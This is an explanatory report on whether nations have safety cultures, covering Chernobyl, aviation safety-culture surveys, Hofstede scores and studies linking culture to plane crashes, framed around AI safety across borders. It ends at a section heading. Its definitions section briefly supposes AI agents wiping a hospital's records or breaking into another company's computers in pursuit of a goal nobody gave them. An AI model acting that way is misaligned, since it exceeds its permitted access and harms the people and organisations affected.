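# National safety cultures and the safety of AI systems used across borders

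## What is a safety culture, and can a nation have one?

Safety culture is the set of shared values, beliefs and habits that determines how much weight an organisation gives to safety in practice. The idea comes from the nuclear industry, and researchers have since applied it to aviation, oil drilling, medicine and, more recently, artificial intelligence. A handful of companies in a few countries build the most capable AI systems, and people almost everywhere use them, so many users depend on the safety habits of a company in another country.

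Some analysts think the safety of an AI system depends heavily on its country of origin. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, claims that AI catastrophes are especially likely to originate in China. Before anyone can test a claim like that, they need to know what a safety culture is and whether a whole country can have one.

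### A term from Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during an electrical test. The staff wanted to know whether a turbine could power essential equipment for a short while after they cut off its steam. While they prepared the test, the reactor's output fell too low. They pulled most of the control rods, which slow the chain reaction, out of the core, but this raised the output to only 200 megawatts, and the test plan required at least 700. They had also disabled an automatic shutdown that the test would otherwise have triggered. Once the test began, steam bubbles spread through the cooling water. At low power, more steam speeds up the reaction in this type of reactor, and within seconds the power rose out of control.

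That August, more than 500 experts met in Vienna to hear the Soviet engineers' account. INSAG, an advisory group to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), then took a week to write the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). INSAG traced the root cause to the "human element" and concluded that formal procedures needed to be supplemented by a "nuclear safety culture". It did not define the phrase, but the industry adopted it. Five years later, in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), INSAG defined safety culture as the collection of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and in individuals, which ensures that nuclear safety issues receive, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance".

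INSAG divided safety culture into a framework, which managers have to provide, and the response of the staff working within it. It expected everyone in the industry to read this description and say they already did all of it, so it added a long list of questions that an organisation could use to examine itself.

INSAG revised its account of the accident in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), reporting that the control rods had a design fault. When a fully withdrawn rod began to drop back into the core, it first displaced water at the bottom and briefly sped up the reaction there, so the attempt to shut the reactor down probably contributed decisively to the explosion. Engineers had found this fault at another Soviet plant in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants about it and said he would correct it, but did not. INSAG also found that some of what it had called violations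 by the operators had broken no rules. For example, no rule at the time forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts. A Soviet commission, whose findings the IAEA reprinted, cited psychological studies that found the Chernobyl staff no better and no worse than the staff of other Soviet nuclear plants.

INSAG still thought the operators had acted badly, but it now found safety culture deficient among the designers and regulators too, "at the national level as well as locally". So the group that coined the term was willing to apply it to a nation, or at least to a nation's nuclear sector.

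INSAG first blamed safety culture on the basis of an account that left out the faulty rods. When it later considered the rods, it blamed safety culture more broadly. A sceptic could question this explanation, because one that survives such a large change in the known facts is hard to prove wrong. It may still be true, but this is a good reason to measure safety culture before accidents as well as judge it afterwards.

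People were drawn to national explanations of nuclear accidents from the start, and blaming an accident on somebody else's culture gives them an excuse not to learn from it. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, Anatoly Aleksandrov, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, declared in Pravda that such a thing could happen only in a capitalist country, where profit counts for more than safety. The IAEA later found that the Soviet Union had failed to act on the lessons of Three Mile Island. After Chernobyl, a spokesman for the nuclear industry said in Time's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* that the Soviet findings meant little for the United States, which had better technology and procedures. In the same article, a critic from the Union of Concerned Scientists thought the same comedy of errors was quite consistent with what he had seen at American plants.

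### Culture, climate and written rules

An organisation can comply with a rule without taking the danger behind it seriously. For hours before the Chernobyl accident, the staff ran the reactor at half power with its emergency cooling system switched off. The rules allowed this with special approval, which the chief engineer had given. INSAG believed that it played no part in the explosion, but still counted it as a sign of poor safety culture because nobody had needed the system to be off for so long. *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry*, a study from the National Academies, the United States' main scientific advisory body, similarly describes safety culture as what people do and decide when no one is watching.

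Safety climate is narrower than safety culture. It is what staff say about safety in their workplace at a given time. Suppose a refinery surveys its workers in March, and two thirds agree that their manager would back them if they stopped a job over a safety worry. This is a result about climate, and a new manager could change it by June. The refinery's culture shows in things like what the night shift usually does about an odd pressure reading when a tanker is waiting to load. The usual distinction, according to Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2018), is that researchers study culture through observation and interviews and climate through questionnaires.

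Safety culture and safety climate get mixed up. *Safety Climate in Organizations* (Griffin and Curcuruto, 2016) describes climate as the visible surface of culture and points out that many studies with "safety culture" in the title use climate surveys. A safety culture "score" may therefore record only the answers employees were willing to give on a survey.

### Where the country scores come from

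National culture means values and norms that are more common in one country than in another. Most attempts to measure it go back to Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist. Between 1967 and 1973, the computer company IBM surveyed the values of its employees around the world. Hofstede compared the answers by country and used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. He treated each group as a "dimension" and gave each country a score on it. The scores are meaningful only in comparison with those of other countries.

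Power distance is how far people accept unequal power and defer to those who hold it. One of the survey questions used to measure it asked how often employees were afraid to disagree with their managers. Safety researchers had good reason to take an interest, since in many accidents a junior person noticed the danger and had to choose whether to say so. Telling colleagues or superiors about a danger is called speaking up, or safety voice in the research literature. Griffin and Curcuruto suggest that schemes that involve workers in managing safety may be a better fit where power distance is low.

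Uncertainty avoidance is how threatened people feel by ambiguous or unknown situations. Countries with high scores tend to favour strict codes of behaviour and distrust unconventional behaviour. This differs from disliking risk, because someone who hates ambiguity may still drive too fast on a familiar road. The trait's effect on accident rates is unclear. Respect for rules should help prevent accidents, but it could also make people slow to report that a rule is wrong.

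Individualism is the degree to which people see themselves as responsible mainly for themselves and their close family, rather than as members of a larger group that protects them in return for loyalty. Its effect on safety is the least clear of the three, because loyalty might lead a worker to protect colleagues from a hazard or from an investigation.

There are serious objections to Hofstede's scores. The original data are more than fifty years old and come from one company, IBM. Hofstede regarded the single employer as a strength because differences between employers could not explain differences between countries. But IBM employees in a poor country around 1970 were hardly typical of its population, and a few hundred of them can represent the nation only if everyone in it is assumed to share one culture. The French researcher Philippe d'Iribarne added that the labels are too broad, since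 accepting a hierarchy at work differs from accepting unequal power in society as a whole. The scores remain popular because they are cheap to use and cover dozens of countries, and much of the research on culture and accidents uses them, including studies of plane crashes.

### Why an average says little about a person or a company

Even if country scores were perfectly accurate, people could still commit the ecological fallacy by assuming that a group's average describes its individual members.

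Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how willing people are to contradict their boss. Country A averages 60 and country B averages 50, and scores within each country are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20. Despite the ten-point gap, if you pick one person at random from each country, the person from B will be the more outspoken about 36 times in 100, so knowing their countries predicts who is more outspoken only a little better than a coin toss.

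The national average is an even weaker guide to companies, because companies choose their staff. About 31% of people in B score above A's average of 60. A firm in B that hired only from that group would have a workforce averaging about 73, making it far more outspoken than the typical firm in A. Training and management could widen or close that gap. An AI developer with a few thousand highly selected employees, many of them from abroad, is among the employers that least resemble a random sample of their country.

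A related error is to infer causes from national correlations. Even if countries with high power distance had more industrial accidents, it would not follow that deferential workers have more accidents than outspoken ones in the same factory. Poverty, for example, might raise both power distance and accident rates at the national level.

### Three meanings of "national safety culture"

A country's "safety culture" can mean several things. Reader et al. (2015) trace some of the confusion to the origins of the research, in which anthropologists stressed the beliefs of a whole society while others stressed the policies of organisations. This report uses the term broadly to mean a country's typical way of handling technological danger, which has three parts that need separating.

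A national safety culture includes public attitudes, meaning how much danger people tolerate, from which sources, and whom they trust to control it. It also includes institutions, such as the regulators, courts and press that can force a company to take care or expose it when it doesn't. INSAG placed the "national basis" of safety culture at this institutional level, in legislation, and asked for regulators with enough staff, money and power to work without undue interference, which IAEA guidance has called for since 1991. The third part is the habits of an industry, such as whether its engineers report near misses and whether its managers delay a launch when a test goes badly.

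These need not agree. The Soviet Union had demanding design requirements for nuclear plants, but its authorities approved the Chernobyl type of reactor even though it failed to meet many of them. The habits of regulators and industry thus differed from the written law. A country could also have a nervous public, almost no AI law and one unusually careful AI company, or a relaxed public and a strict regulator. Safety also varies between industries, so a country with a very safe airline can still have deadly roads.

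A nation can have a safety culture in the loose sense that its laws, attitudes and industrial habits may share a recognisable approach to safety. The IAEA's current definition allows for this because it adds institutions to the organisations and individuals in the 1991 definition. But evidence about one part is not evidence about the others. We can learn very little from an opinion poll on AI about what a laboratory does with a worrying test result, and little from a strict law until somebody enforces it.

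### Accidents, catastrophes and the companies involved

An AI accident is harm from an AI system that its developer and operator did not intend. Misuse is harm that somebody uses the system to cause on purpose. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by running commands on a computer) causes an accident if it wipes a hospital's records while clearing disk space, whereas an extortionist who uses the same agent to lock the records is misusing it. It is also an accident if an agent breaks into another company's computers in pursuit of a goal nobody gave it, even if the break-in looks deliberate. Safety culture affects accidents most directly, though a careless developer also makes misuse easier.

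Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event so large that a state cannot manage it at first, short of the collapse of civilisation. This definition follows CNAS, which sorts crises by the level of response they require: local for an emergency, regional for a disaster, and the highest level of the state for a catastrophe. An existential event would overwhelm every state. CNAS also counts events that a government mismanages at first as catastrophes, so the same accident could be a catastrophe in one country and a disaster in a better-run one. Comparing countries on this measure therefore partly compares how well their governments handle crises.

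A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models among the most capable of their time, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Many of these companies publish a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will find and limit severe risks from its models. A safety framework is a written rule in the sense described above. It may reflect a strong safety culture or substitute for a missing one, and readers can't tell which from the text alone.

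An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer's habits shape the model until its release. After that, the developer cannot recall the copies, and much depends on the habits of whoever runs them, in whatever country.

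## How is safety culture measured, and can scores be compared across countries?

An assessment of an organisation's safety culture has to cover what people do and think as well as what they have written down. Nuclear power and air traffic control have long experience with such assessments. Serious accidents in these fields are too rare to judge a plant or control centre by counting them.

### How an assessment works

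Nuclear operators can assess their own safety culture using the IAEA's handbook *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016). Management appoints a team of about 8 to 12 people from different levels and departments, including at least one specialist in safety culture. The team gathers evidence in several ways and analyses each kind separately before combining them, so that one memorable interview doesn't influence what members look for in the files. The team first describes the culture it finds, and only later compares it with the IAEA's idea of a good one.

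An assessment team can start with policies, procedures, budgets and accident investigations, which show how the organisation means to behave. These documents can also reveal weaknesses, such as a backlog of procedures that need revising, or investigations in which nobody asked what management did wrong. But managers may have written a policy mainly to satisfy a regulator, or copied it from another plant. The team can't tell from the document alone whether anyone follows the policy, or even knows it exists.

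The assessment team watches people at work to see how colleagues treat each other, what they pay attention to and what state they leave the workplace in. But people behave differently when somebody is watching, so if safety culture is what they do when nobody is watching, observers will struggle to see it. Observers also tend to notice problems in their own field and miss others, and they can easily conclude too much from a few incidents.

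Interviews are better at revealing how people reason. An interviewer might ask how the plant makes decisions about operational safety, then mostly listen, noting which subjects the person dwells on and which they avoid. But interviews aren't anonymous, and people who think the interviewer represents management will be careful about what they say. Assessment teams also hold group discussions, where they can observe how the hierarchy affects who speaks. If the young technicians say nothing while the department head is in the room, the team learns something about the hierarchy but still doesn't know what the technicians think.

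A team can give everyone an anonymous questionnaire and repeat it later to see what has changed. Because a questionnaire records perceptions, it may pick up a symptom without its cause. The IAEA also warns that the numbers can look more precise than they are, and that a response rate below 70% makes the results less valid. The safety office of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, fell well short of that, with answers from 30% of its staff in 2022 and 37% in 2023, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024). The completed forms don't show whether the others were frightened, content or busy.

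At the end, the team reports to management and staff, preferably in a discussion so that staff can correct any misreading. The IAEA advises the team to return 6 to 18 months later to check whether the promised changes have happened.

European air traffic control puts much more emphasis on this last step. *Learning Curve* (Kirwan, Reader and colleagues, 2019) describes the method of EUROCONTROL, the organisation that manages Europe's air traffic network. A third party, usually a university, collects the questionnaire answers first, so neither EUROCONTROL nor the employer sees the raw data. After about a month, the survey team takes the results to workshops with groups of controllers, engineers or managers and asks them what explains the scores. Some employers consider the workshops the most valuable part. The process takes between six months and a year.

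The drawback of a self-assessment is that the people judging the culture belong to it. The IAEA therefore also sends teams of outsiders, who use the same five methods. Inspectors from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, add case studies and look for unwritten norms that may differ from a company's stated policies. Outsiders can speak frankly at less risk to themselves, but they don't have as long to learn how the organization works.

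### The European air traffic questionnaire

EUROCONTROL developed its survey after a runway collision at Milan in 2001 and a mid-air collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, in 2002. The industry saw signs of poor safety culture in both. More than 30 national air traffic providers, the organisations that run air traffic control in each country, have since used the method, according to LSE's *Measuring and improving safety culture in the aviation industry*. (Researchers at LSE, the London School of Economics, help to run the survey.)

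Reader, Noort and colleagues (2015), in *Safety sans frontières*, tested a version with 19 statements, which staff rate on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The statements cover six dimensions:

| Dimension | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| Management commitment to safety | "My manager would always support me if I had a concern about safety" |
| Collaborating for safety | "People who raise safety issues are seen as troublemakers" |
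| Incident reporting | "Voicing concerns about safety is encouraged" |
| Communication | "We learn lessons from safety related incident or occurrence investigations" |
| Colleague commitment to safety | "My colleagues are committed to safety" |
| Safety support | "We have sufficient staff to do our work safely" |

Disagreeing with the statement about troublemakers counts as a positive answer. Newer versions of the survey have about 55 questions covering up to 11 dimensions, including fatigue and speaking up.

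When Kirwan and colleagues took the survey to other parts of aviation, they had to rewrite more of it the further they moved from daily operations. Aircraft designers at Airbus needed rather different questions from controllers. At the Dutch airline KLM, the survey showed considerable differences between divisions. In a survey of more than 7,000 European pilots, those on insecure contracts generally gave lower scores than those with permanent jobs. Airlines that use insecure contracts may differ in other ways, but the finding still shows that scores can vary for reasons that have little to do with nationality.

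### Does a question mean the same thing everywhere?

Suppose controllers in two countries get equally good support from their managers. In country A, people readily answer "strongly agree" when asked if the support is good, while in country B they say so only when it is perfect. Country B's average score will be lower even though the support is just as good. A clumsy translation could have the same effect.

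Measurement invariance is the technical name for the absence of this problem. A questionnaire has it if people with the same underlying opinion give the same answers, on average, whichever country they are in. In the standard statistical model, a person's answer to a question is

answer = *a* + *b* × *opinion* + random error

where *b*, the loading, is how strongly the answer rises with the underlying opinion, and *a*, the intercept, is the level it starts from. In the example, *a* is lower in country B.

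Researchers test for invariance in stages. They first check that the questions fall into the same groups in every country. If answers about managers go together in one country but not in another, the survey may not be measuring the same thing in both. Next they require the loadings to be equal, and if the model still fits the data, they can compare correlations across countries. To compare averages, they normally need equal intercepts too, which is often the hardest stage to pass.

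Reader and colleagues ran these tests on answers from 17 European countries, collected between 2011 and 2013. The respondents were 5,176 operational staff, such as air traffic controllers, and 1,230 managers. The researchers sorted them into eight groups by region (north, south, east and west) and job, so they compared regions rather than individual countries. They measured how well the model fit the answers with an index on which 1 is a perfect fit, and treated a fall of more than about 0.01 as a real deterioration.

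The questions fell into the same six dimensions in all eight groups. Requiring equal loadings lowered model fit by 0.011 and then 0.008, which is tolerable. Requiring equal intercepts lowered it by 0.152, a clear failure. When only managers were required to have equal intercepts, the drop was a borderline 0.015, so most of the misfit came from the operational staff.

Reader and colleagues took this as a sign that safety culture itself may differ between regions. They could be right, but the test can't show it. Their model also assumed that the average opinion was the same in every group, so it would have fitted equally badly whether staff in the south had worse opinions of their employers or used the scale differently. The study is good evidence that the questionnaire measures the same kinds of things across Europe, but much weaker evidence that a 3.5 in one region means the same as a 3.5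 in another.

Europe is also a fairly easy case, since these organisations do the same job under many of the same rules. Reader and colleagues note that safety questionnaires developed in Western workplaces have worked poorly in some Asian ones. A comparison between American and Chinese companies, for example, would have to pass these tests again.

Fear can also distort survey answers. *Assessment of workplace safety climate among power sector employees* found that staff of local companies in Pakistan's power industry rated their managers higher than they rated their fellow workers. The paper attributes this to fear of retaliation, although the survey was anonymous. This explanation is only inferred from the pattern of answers, and some of the managers may have deserved their ratings. But if people in steep hierarchies do hold back criticism, their scores will be too high.

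### Which countries score lower?

Scores in the European surveys are in fact lower where hierarchies are steeper. If fear is also at work, the true gap could be larger than the measured one. Reader and colleagues found the largest regional differences in incident reporting, which covers whether staff think they can report a mistake safely. These are the averages out of 5:

| Region | Operational staff | Managers | Gap |
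|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Europe | 4.08 | 4.17 | 0.09 |
| Western Europe | 3.23 | 3.42 | 0.19 |
| Eastern Europe | 3.00 | 3.37 | 0.37 |
| Southern Europe | 2.26 | 3.55 | 1.29 |

Region accounted for between 7% and 23% of the variation in scores, depending on the dimension. The researchers also compared the scores with Hofstede's national culture scores and found that safety culture scores tended to be lower in countries with more uncertainty avoidance or power distance. The correlations with uncertainty avoidance ranged from −0.27 for colleague commitment to −0.40 for incident reporting, and those with power distance ranged from −0.16 to −0.28.

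These are respectable correlations, but there are several reasons to treat them with caution:

- About 6,400 people took part, but they shared only 17 sets of national scores. For a question about countries, the sample is closer to 17 than to 6,400.
- Northern Europe has the lowest average on all five of Hofstede's dimensions. The study therefore can't say which of them matters, or whether the cause is something else about northern Europe, such as money or regulation.
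- One provider supplied 1,258 of the 1,916 operational staff from the south. The low southern scores may say as much about that employer as about southern Europe.
- The response rate was below 70% at 11 of the 17 providers, and at two of them it was below 25%.

Noort, Reader and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between national culture and safety culture*, studied uncertainty avoidance in a larger sample of 13,616 air traffic staff in 21 European countries. Safety culture scores were again lower where uncertainty avoidance was higher. They suggest that people who dislike ambiguity worry more about risk, rely more on written procedures, are less open to other points of view and are more nervous about reporting an incident. This explanation is a theory, and a survey taken at one time can't show that uncertainty avoidance causes lower scores.

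*Safety culture and power* (Tear, Reader and colleagues, 2020) found that, among 13,573 staff of 21 national providers, managers rated safety culture higher than frontline staff did. In countries with high power distance, scores were lower and the gap between managers and frontline staff was wider. People assessing a company from outside often talk mainly to managers, who would therefore be least reliable as guides to safety culture in the places where staff find it hardest to speak up.

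The earlier figures only partly fit this result. Power distance is highest in eastern Europe, but the gap there was fairly small. The much larger gap was in the south, where a single provider dominates the sample. The three studies are also not independent confirmations, because the same group of researchers carried out all of them within the EUROCONTROL programme, and the two later samples are so similar in size that they probably consist of mostly the same people.

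### Adjusting for national norms

If safety culture scores fall as uncertainty avoidance rises, an air traffic provider in a country that Hofstede scored very high on uncertainty avoidance, such as Greece or Portugal, will tend to score lower than one in Denmark, however good its managers are. Noort and colleagues therefore propose adjusting each provider's score for its country's uncertainty avoidance. They call the result a SIGN score, for "safety culture against international group norms".

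A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that, across many countries, the typical safety culture score is 4.3 minus 0.01 for every point of uncertainty avoidance. Provider A is in a country with an uncertainty avoidance of 30 and scores 3.9. Provider B is in a country where it is 90 and scores 3.6.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Typical score for such a country | 4.0 | 3.4 |
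| Difference from typical | −0.1 | +0.2 |

A's raw score is 0.3 higher than B's. After the adjustment for country, B's score is 0.3 higher than A's, because B scores higher than expected for its country and A scores lower.

Whether to compare raw or adjusted scores depends on why scores are lower in countries like B. If people there simply answer questionnaires more negatively, the raw scores understate B's safety culture, and the adjustment corrects that error. But if controllers there report fewer near misses because they fear the consequences, the adjustment hides a real danger, since aircraft over B are no safer just because its controllers report more than their national culture would predict.

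Noort and colleagues' explanation is mostly of this second kind, since they think national culture affects how people manage safety as well as how they fill in forms. On that view, the adjusted score suits their purpose of helping providers find good practices among others that face similar habits. It is the wrong score for judging where an accident is more likely. A passenger, or a foreign user of any hazardous technology, should care about the unadjusted level of safety.

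Another problem is that anything else that correlates with uncertainty avoidance, such as staffing or the quality of regulation, also affects a country's typical score. The adjustment therefore makes partial allowance for those factors in a provider's score as well.

Establishing whether safety culture scores can be compared across countries requires evidence that doesn't depend on opinion, so more questionnaires won't settle it. Radar data, for example, can show when two aircraft came too close. Investigators could compare those events with the ones controllers reported to see whether staff in low-scoring countries actually report less.

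The public can't compare countries' scores, because Reader and colleagues don't say which country got which score. They feared that a poor result would bring political pressure, and that air traffic providers would respond by hiding problems or encouraging staff to give favorable answers. CANSO, an association of these providers that runs a 16-question survey, also publishes its comparisons anonymously. Public ratings of AI companies could also create pressure to hide problems or influence staff's answers.

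### Do the scores predict accidents?

Safety culture scores matter little unless organisations with better scores have fewer accidents. The European surveys can't show whether they do, because Reader and colleagues collected no accident data. Such data would hardly have helped anyway, because fatal air traffic control accidents are so rare in Europe. According to LSE, one large provider said its incident reports rose by 80% after it took part in the programme. This is probably good news, since it suggests staff had become more willing to report, but reports would also rise if there were more incidents.

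Better evidence comes from industries where workers get hurt more often, because researchers can compare questionnaire scores with injury records. Workplaces with better safety climate scores tend to have fewer injuries. Reader and colleagues cite earlier research that links a stronger safety culture to better safety performance.

Part of this link may exist because accidents lower scores, though. People who have seen a colleague hurt naturally rate their employer's safety lower. A high score may therefore mean only that the workplace has not had an accident yet.

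Most workplace injuries are unlike a mid-air collision or a reactor explosion. A factory that prevents falls and crushed fingers isn't necessarily good at preventing a rare disaster with several causes, and having few accidents can leave it with less to learn from. At Boeing's European research company, Kirwan and colleagues found that accidents were so rare that staff collected little information about the small failures that might precede one. The company responded by encouraging staff to report near misses.

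## Does national culture change accident rates in aviation and other hazardous industries?

Aviation is a good place to look for an effect of national culture on accidents. Airlines everywhere fly similar aircraft under similar rules, and investigators publish detailed accounts of crashes, often with a transcript of what the pilots said. Some researchers have compared countries' accident records, and others have read the transcripts to see whether junior pilots kept quiet when they should have spoken up.

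### Comparing countries' accident records

Soeters and Boer (2000), in *Culture and flight safety in military aviation*, compared the air forces of 14 NATO countries by accident losses per 10,000 flying hours. Losses tended to be higher in countries with higher Hofstede scores for power distance and uncertainty avoidance, and lower in more individualistic countries. The pattern was similar after they allowed for the share of accidents due to mechanical failure.

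Fourteen countries is a small sample, though. A correlation across 14 points has to exceed about 0.53 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and one or two unusual air forces can change the correlation a lot. Some of NATO's poorer members, such as Turkey, Portugal and Greece, also have much higher power distance scores than Denmark or Germany, so the result could partly reflect how much each country spends on aircraft and training.

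Enomoto and Geisler (2017), in *Culture and Plane Crashes*, tried to separate culture from money. They counted plane accidents in 68 countries from 1970 to 2012, leaving out hijackings and attacks. They then used regression, which estimates how the number of accidents changes with one factor while the others stay the same. With power distance as the cultural score, their equation is roughly

accidents = −2.1 + 0.000005 × *flights* − 0.0006 × *income* + 3.0 × *weather* + 0.498 × *power distance*

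Income is gross domestic product (GDP) per head in dollars, adjusted for price differences. Weather is the number of inches of rain and snow that fall in freezing months.

Suppose two countries have the same number of flights, the same income and the same weather, but one has a power distance score of 80 and the other 70. The equation predicts about five more accidents (10 × 0.498) in the first country over the 43 years. An income about $8,300 lower per person predicts the same increase. The power distance estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about one extra accident to about nine.

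Enomoto and Geisler reran the regression three times, replacing power distance with a different Hofstede score each time. More individualistic countries had fewer accidents. Uncertainty avoidance had no significant effect, and neither did masculinity, Hofstede's name for how competitive and assertive a society is. The models with the two significant scores, power distance and individualism, explained 92.4% and 92.5% of the variation in accidents, only 0.3 and 0.4 percentage points more than the 92.1% explained by each of the other two models.

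Almost all of the explained variation comes from the number of flights. American airlines made 298 million flights, about ten times as many as those of any other country, and the United States had 1,335 accidents. Any model that includes flights will get the American total roughly right and therefore appear to fit the data well. For the same reason, the tiny gain from adding culture doesn't prove that culture is unimportant, since five extra accidents would double Luxembourg's total but barely change the American one.

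### Problems with the regression

Enomoto and Geisler modelled the number of accidents in each country, so in their model ten points of power distance add five accidents both in Luxembourg, with fewer than a million flights, and in the United States. This makes little sense, because if deferential co-pilots cause crashes, they should cause more of them where there are more flights. A model of accident rates would allow for this. Their accidents also include those of corporate jets and military transports, while their flights include only those of air carriers, so a country with a large air force will look more dangerous than its airlines are.

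Enomoto and Geisler use income as a proxy for the quality of airports, maintenance and education, but in their data it correlates only weakly with education (0.19), airport investment (0.14) and airport maintenance (0.05). If income misses most of these differences, the estimated effect of power distance may partly reflect them. The weather measure is also crude, since it assigns zero to the Philippines and Indonesia despite their tropical storms.

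Countries that score high on power distance tend to score low on individualism, which is why Enomoto and Geisler tested the scores separately. Their two significant results may therefore reflect a single effect. Eleven Arab countries share one set of scores, including Sudan, which had 135 accidents per million flights, and Qatar, which had fewer than three.

Enomoto and Geisler published their data for every country, so it is easy to make a rough comparison of rates. This table takes the 21 countries with incomes above $30,000 and the 21 with incomes below $10,000, and splits each group at a power distance of 60:

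| Income per head | Power distance | Countries | Median accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $30,000 | Below 60 | 14 | 3.8 |
| Above $30,000 | 60 or more | 7 | 3.0 |
| Below $10,000 | Below 60 | 3 | 15.1 |
| Below $10,000 | 60 or more | 18 | 21.1 |

Poor countries have far more accidents per flight than rich ones. Among the rich countries, those with steeper hierarchies (higher power distance) have slightly lower accident rates, although three of those seven are Gulf states that share the Arab score. Among the poor countries, those with steeper hierarchies have higher accident rates, as the theory predicts, but only three have low power distance, which leaves little to compare the others with. Malaysia has the highest power distance, at 104, and one of the lowest accident rates, at 0.8 per million flights.

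This suggests that the link between power distance and accidents depends heavily on poor countries, where steep hierarchies come with many other disadvantages. It doesn't refute the regression, which uses all 68 countries and controls for income more precisely.

### Did anyone speak up?

The usual explanation for a link between power distance and crashes is that junior pilots notice a danger but don't dare mention it. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, tested this on the transcripts of 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018, involving airlines from 42 countries. Their assistants read 14,128 turns of conversation between captains, first officers and flight engineers, and marked each turn in which someone raised a hazard. They then checked the next three turns to see whether the others acted on the warning, agreed with it, ignored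 it or rejected it.

Somebody spoke up in all but two of the accidents, one of which was the bombing of Air India 182. On average, about 14% of what the crew said raised a hazard, ranging from 1% on Asiana 214, a South Korean flight that crashed at San Francisco in 2013, to 67% on PSA 182. A simple failure to speak up therefore can't explain most of these crashes.

Sometimes speaking up could not have helped much. The first officer of SAS 751 reported engine trouble several times, but the engines had already taken in ice and the crew couldn't fix them. In 33 of the accidents, though, crew members ignored or rejected warnings more than once. On TWA 514, an American flight that hit the ground because it was flying too low, the first officer complained that the altitude reading was "jumping around" and gave him a headache. The captain was trying to see the ground and did not respond. The first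 officer's warning was rather indirect, though he worked for an airline in one of the most individualistic countries in the world.

Crew members spoke up less when others had responded poorly to warnings, although this explained only about 4% of the differences between accidents. Crews also listened to captains more than to junior crew members.

When power distance was 50 points higher, junior crew members were about 1.5 times less likely to raise a hazard, while captains in high power distance countries raised more hazards. The odds that investigators attributed an accident to poor crew interaction rose by about 36% for every ten-point increase in power distance. But Noort and colleagues found almost no connection between power distance and how well crews listened. Captains from high power distance countries seem to hear fewer warnings from their juniors but respond to them about as well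 as other captains do.

This is better evidence for a cultural mechanism than any comparison of national accident totals, because it concerns what people said in the cockpit. But it has a serious gap, because all 172 flights ended in accidents and the sample excludes any flight that landed safely because the first officer spoke up. Speaking up could prevent a great many crashes and still be present in nearly all those that happen. The threshold for speaking up was also low, since one remark about "a lot of birds" was enough. And the researchers knew the airline's country but not the pilots' nationalities, so they estimated the effect of flying for a Malaysian airline, for example, rather than of being Malaysian.

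### The argument about Korean Air

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 flew into a hill about three miles from the airport in Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The radio signal that guides aircraft down to the runway at the right angle was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps and check their altitude at each one.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the captain had failed to brief and fly the approach properly, and that the first officer and flight engineer had failed to monitor him. The FAA's *Boeing 747-300* also lists the contributing factors the NTSB found: the captain's fatigue, the airline's inadequate training, and the FAA's own restriction of a system at Guam that warns of aircraft flying too low. According to the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022), a Korean Air training video had led crews to expect that they could see their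 way in to Guam.

*The Ethnic Theory of Plane Crashes*, a chapter of the journalist Malcolm Gladwell's 2008 book *Outliers*, made the crash famous as an example of culture causing accidents. Gladwell argues that the junior crew members saw the danger but that Korean manners made them only hint at it. The flight engineer said that the weather radar had helped them a lot, which Gladwell interprets as meaning that the captain shouldn't rely on his eyes that night. In an interview, Gladwell called the pilot's culture the single most important variable in whether a plane crashes, ahead of the weather and maintenance. None of the studies above supports a claim that strong.

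The most detailed criticism came from the blog Ask a Korean! (2013), which disputed Gladwell's use of the evidence. He listed seven Korean Air losses between 1978 and 1997, but Soviet fighters had shot at two of the aircraft and North Korean agents had blown up a third. The flight engineer he portrayed as deferential was 58, fourteen years older than the captain, and age also earns respect in Korea. About 90% of the cockpit conversation was in English, although Gladwell credited the airline's later recovery partly to a new rule requiring pilots to speak English. He also wrote that the first officer would have had time to save the plane by taking control six seconds before the crash, but the NTSB said only that the plane might have cleared the hill.

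Gladwell replied that straying into Soviet airspace is evidence about pilots' competence, and that Koreans keep the assumptions of their own culture when they speak English. Both points are reasonable, and much cockpit English consists of standard phrases anyway. A reader of the blog noted that the disputed remarks about the weather were in Korean. In *My Thoughts on Gladwell's Response* (2013), the blogger agreed that Korean Air had a poor record and that the junior crew hadn't spoken forcefully enough. He blamed the record on the airline's rapid growth, which had led it to hire weak pilots and neglect their training.

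One sentence in a transcript can't show whether the flight engineer was giving a polite warning or just chatting, and Gladwell's reading depends on knowing that the plane was about to crash. People are also quicker to look for a cultural explanation when the pilots are foreign. The New Republic's *Asiana Crash* mocked this habit by asking why Europeans cause so many train crashes.

Korean Air's later record is more informative. After the Guam crash, the airline and the South Korean authorities reformed extensively. The airline pilot Patrick Smith, whom Wei quotes in *Asiana Flight 214*, described the cockpits of the 1990s as rigid and authoritarian but said that Korean aviation had since become very different. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, gave South Korea a top assessment in 2008, and South Korean airlines had no passenger deaths from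 2008 to 2012. Over those ten years, the country's pilots remained mostly Korean and its people continued to respect their elders.

Even Gladwell, the best-known advocate of the cultural theory, treats Korean Air's problem as fixable, since he describes the airline as overcoming its cultural legacy. Korean Air changed its management, training and language rules while the state changed its oversight, so it is impossible to say which reform helped most.

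### Countries that nearly caught up

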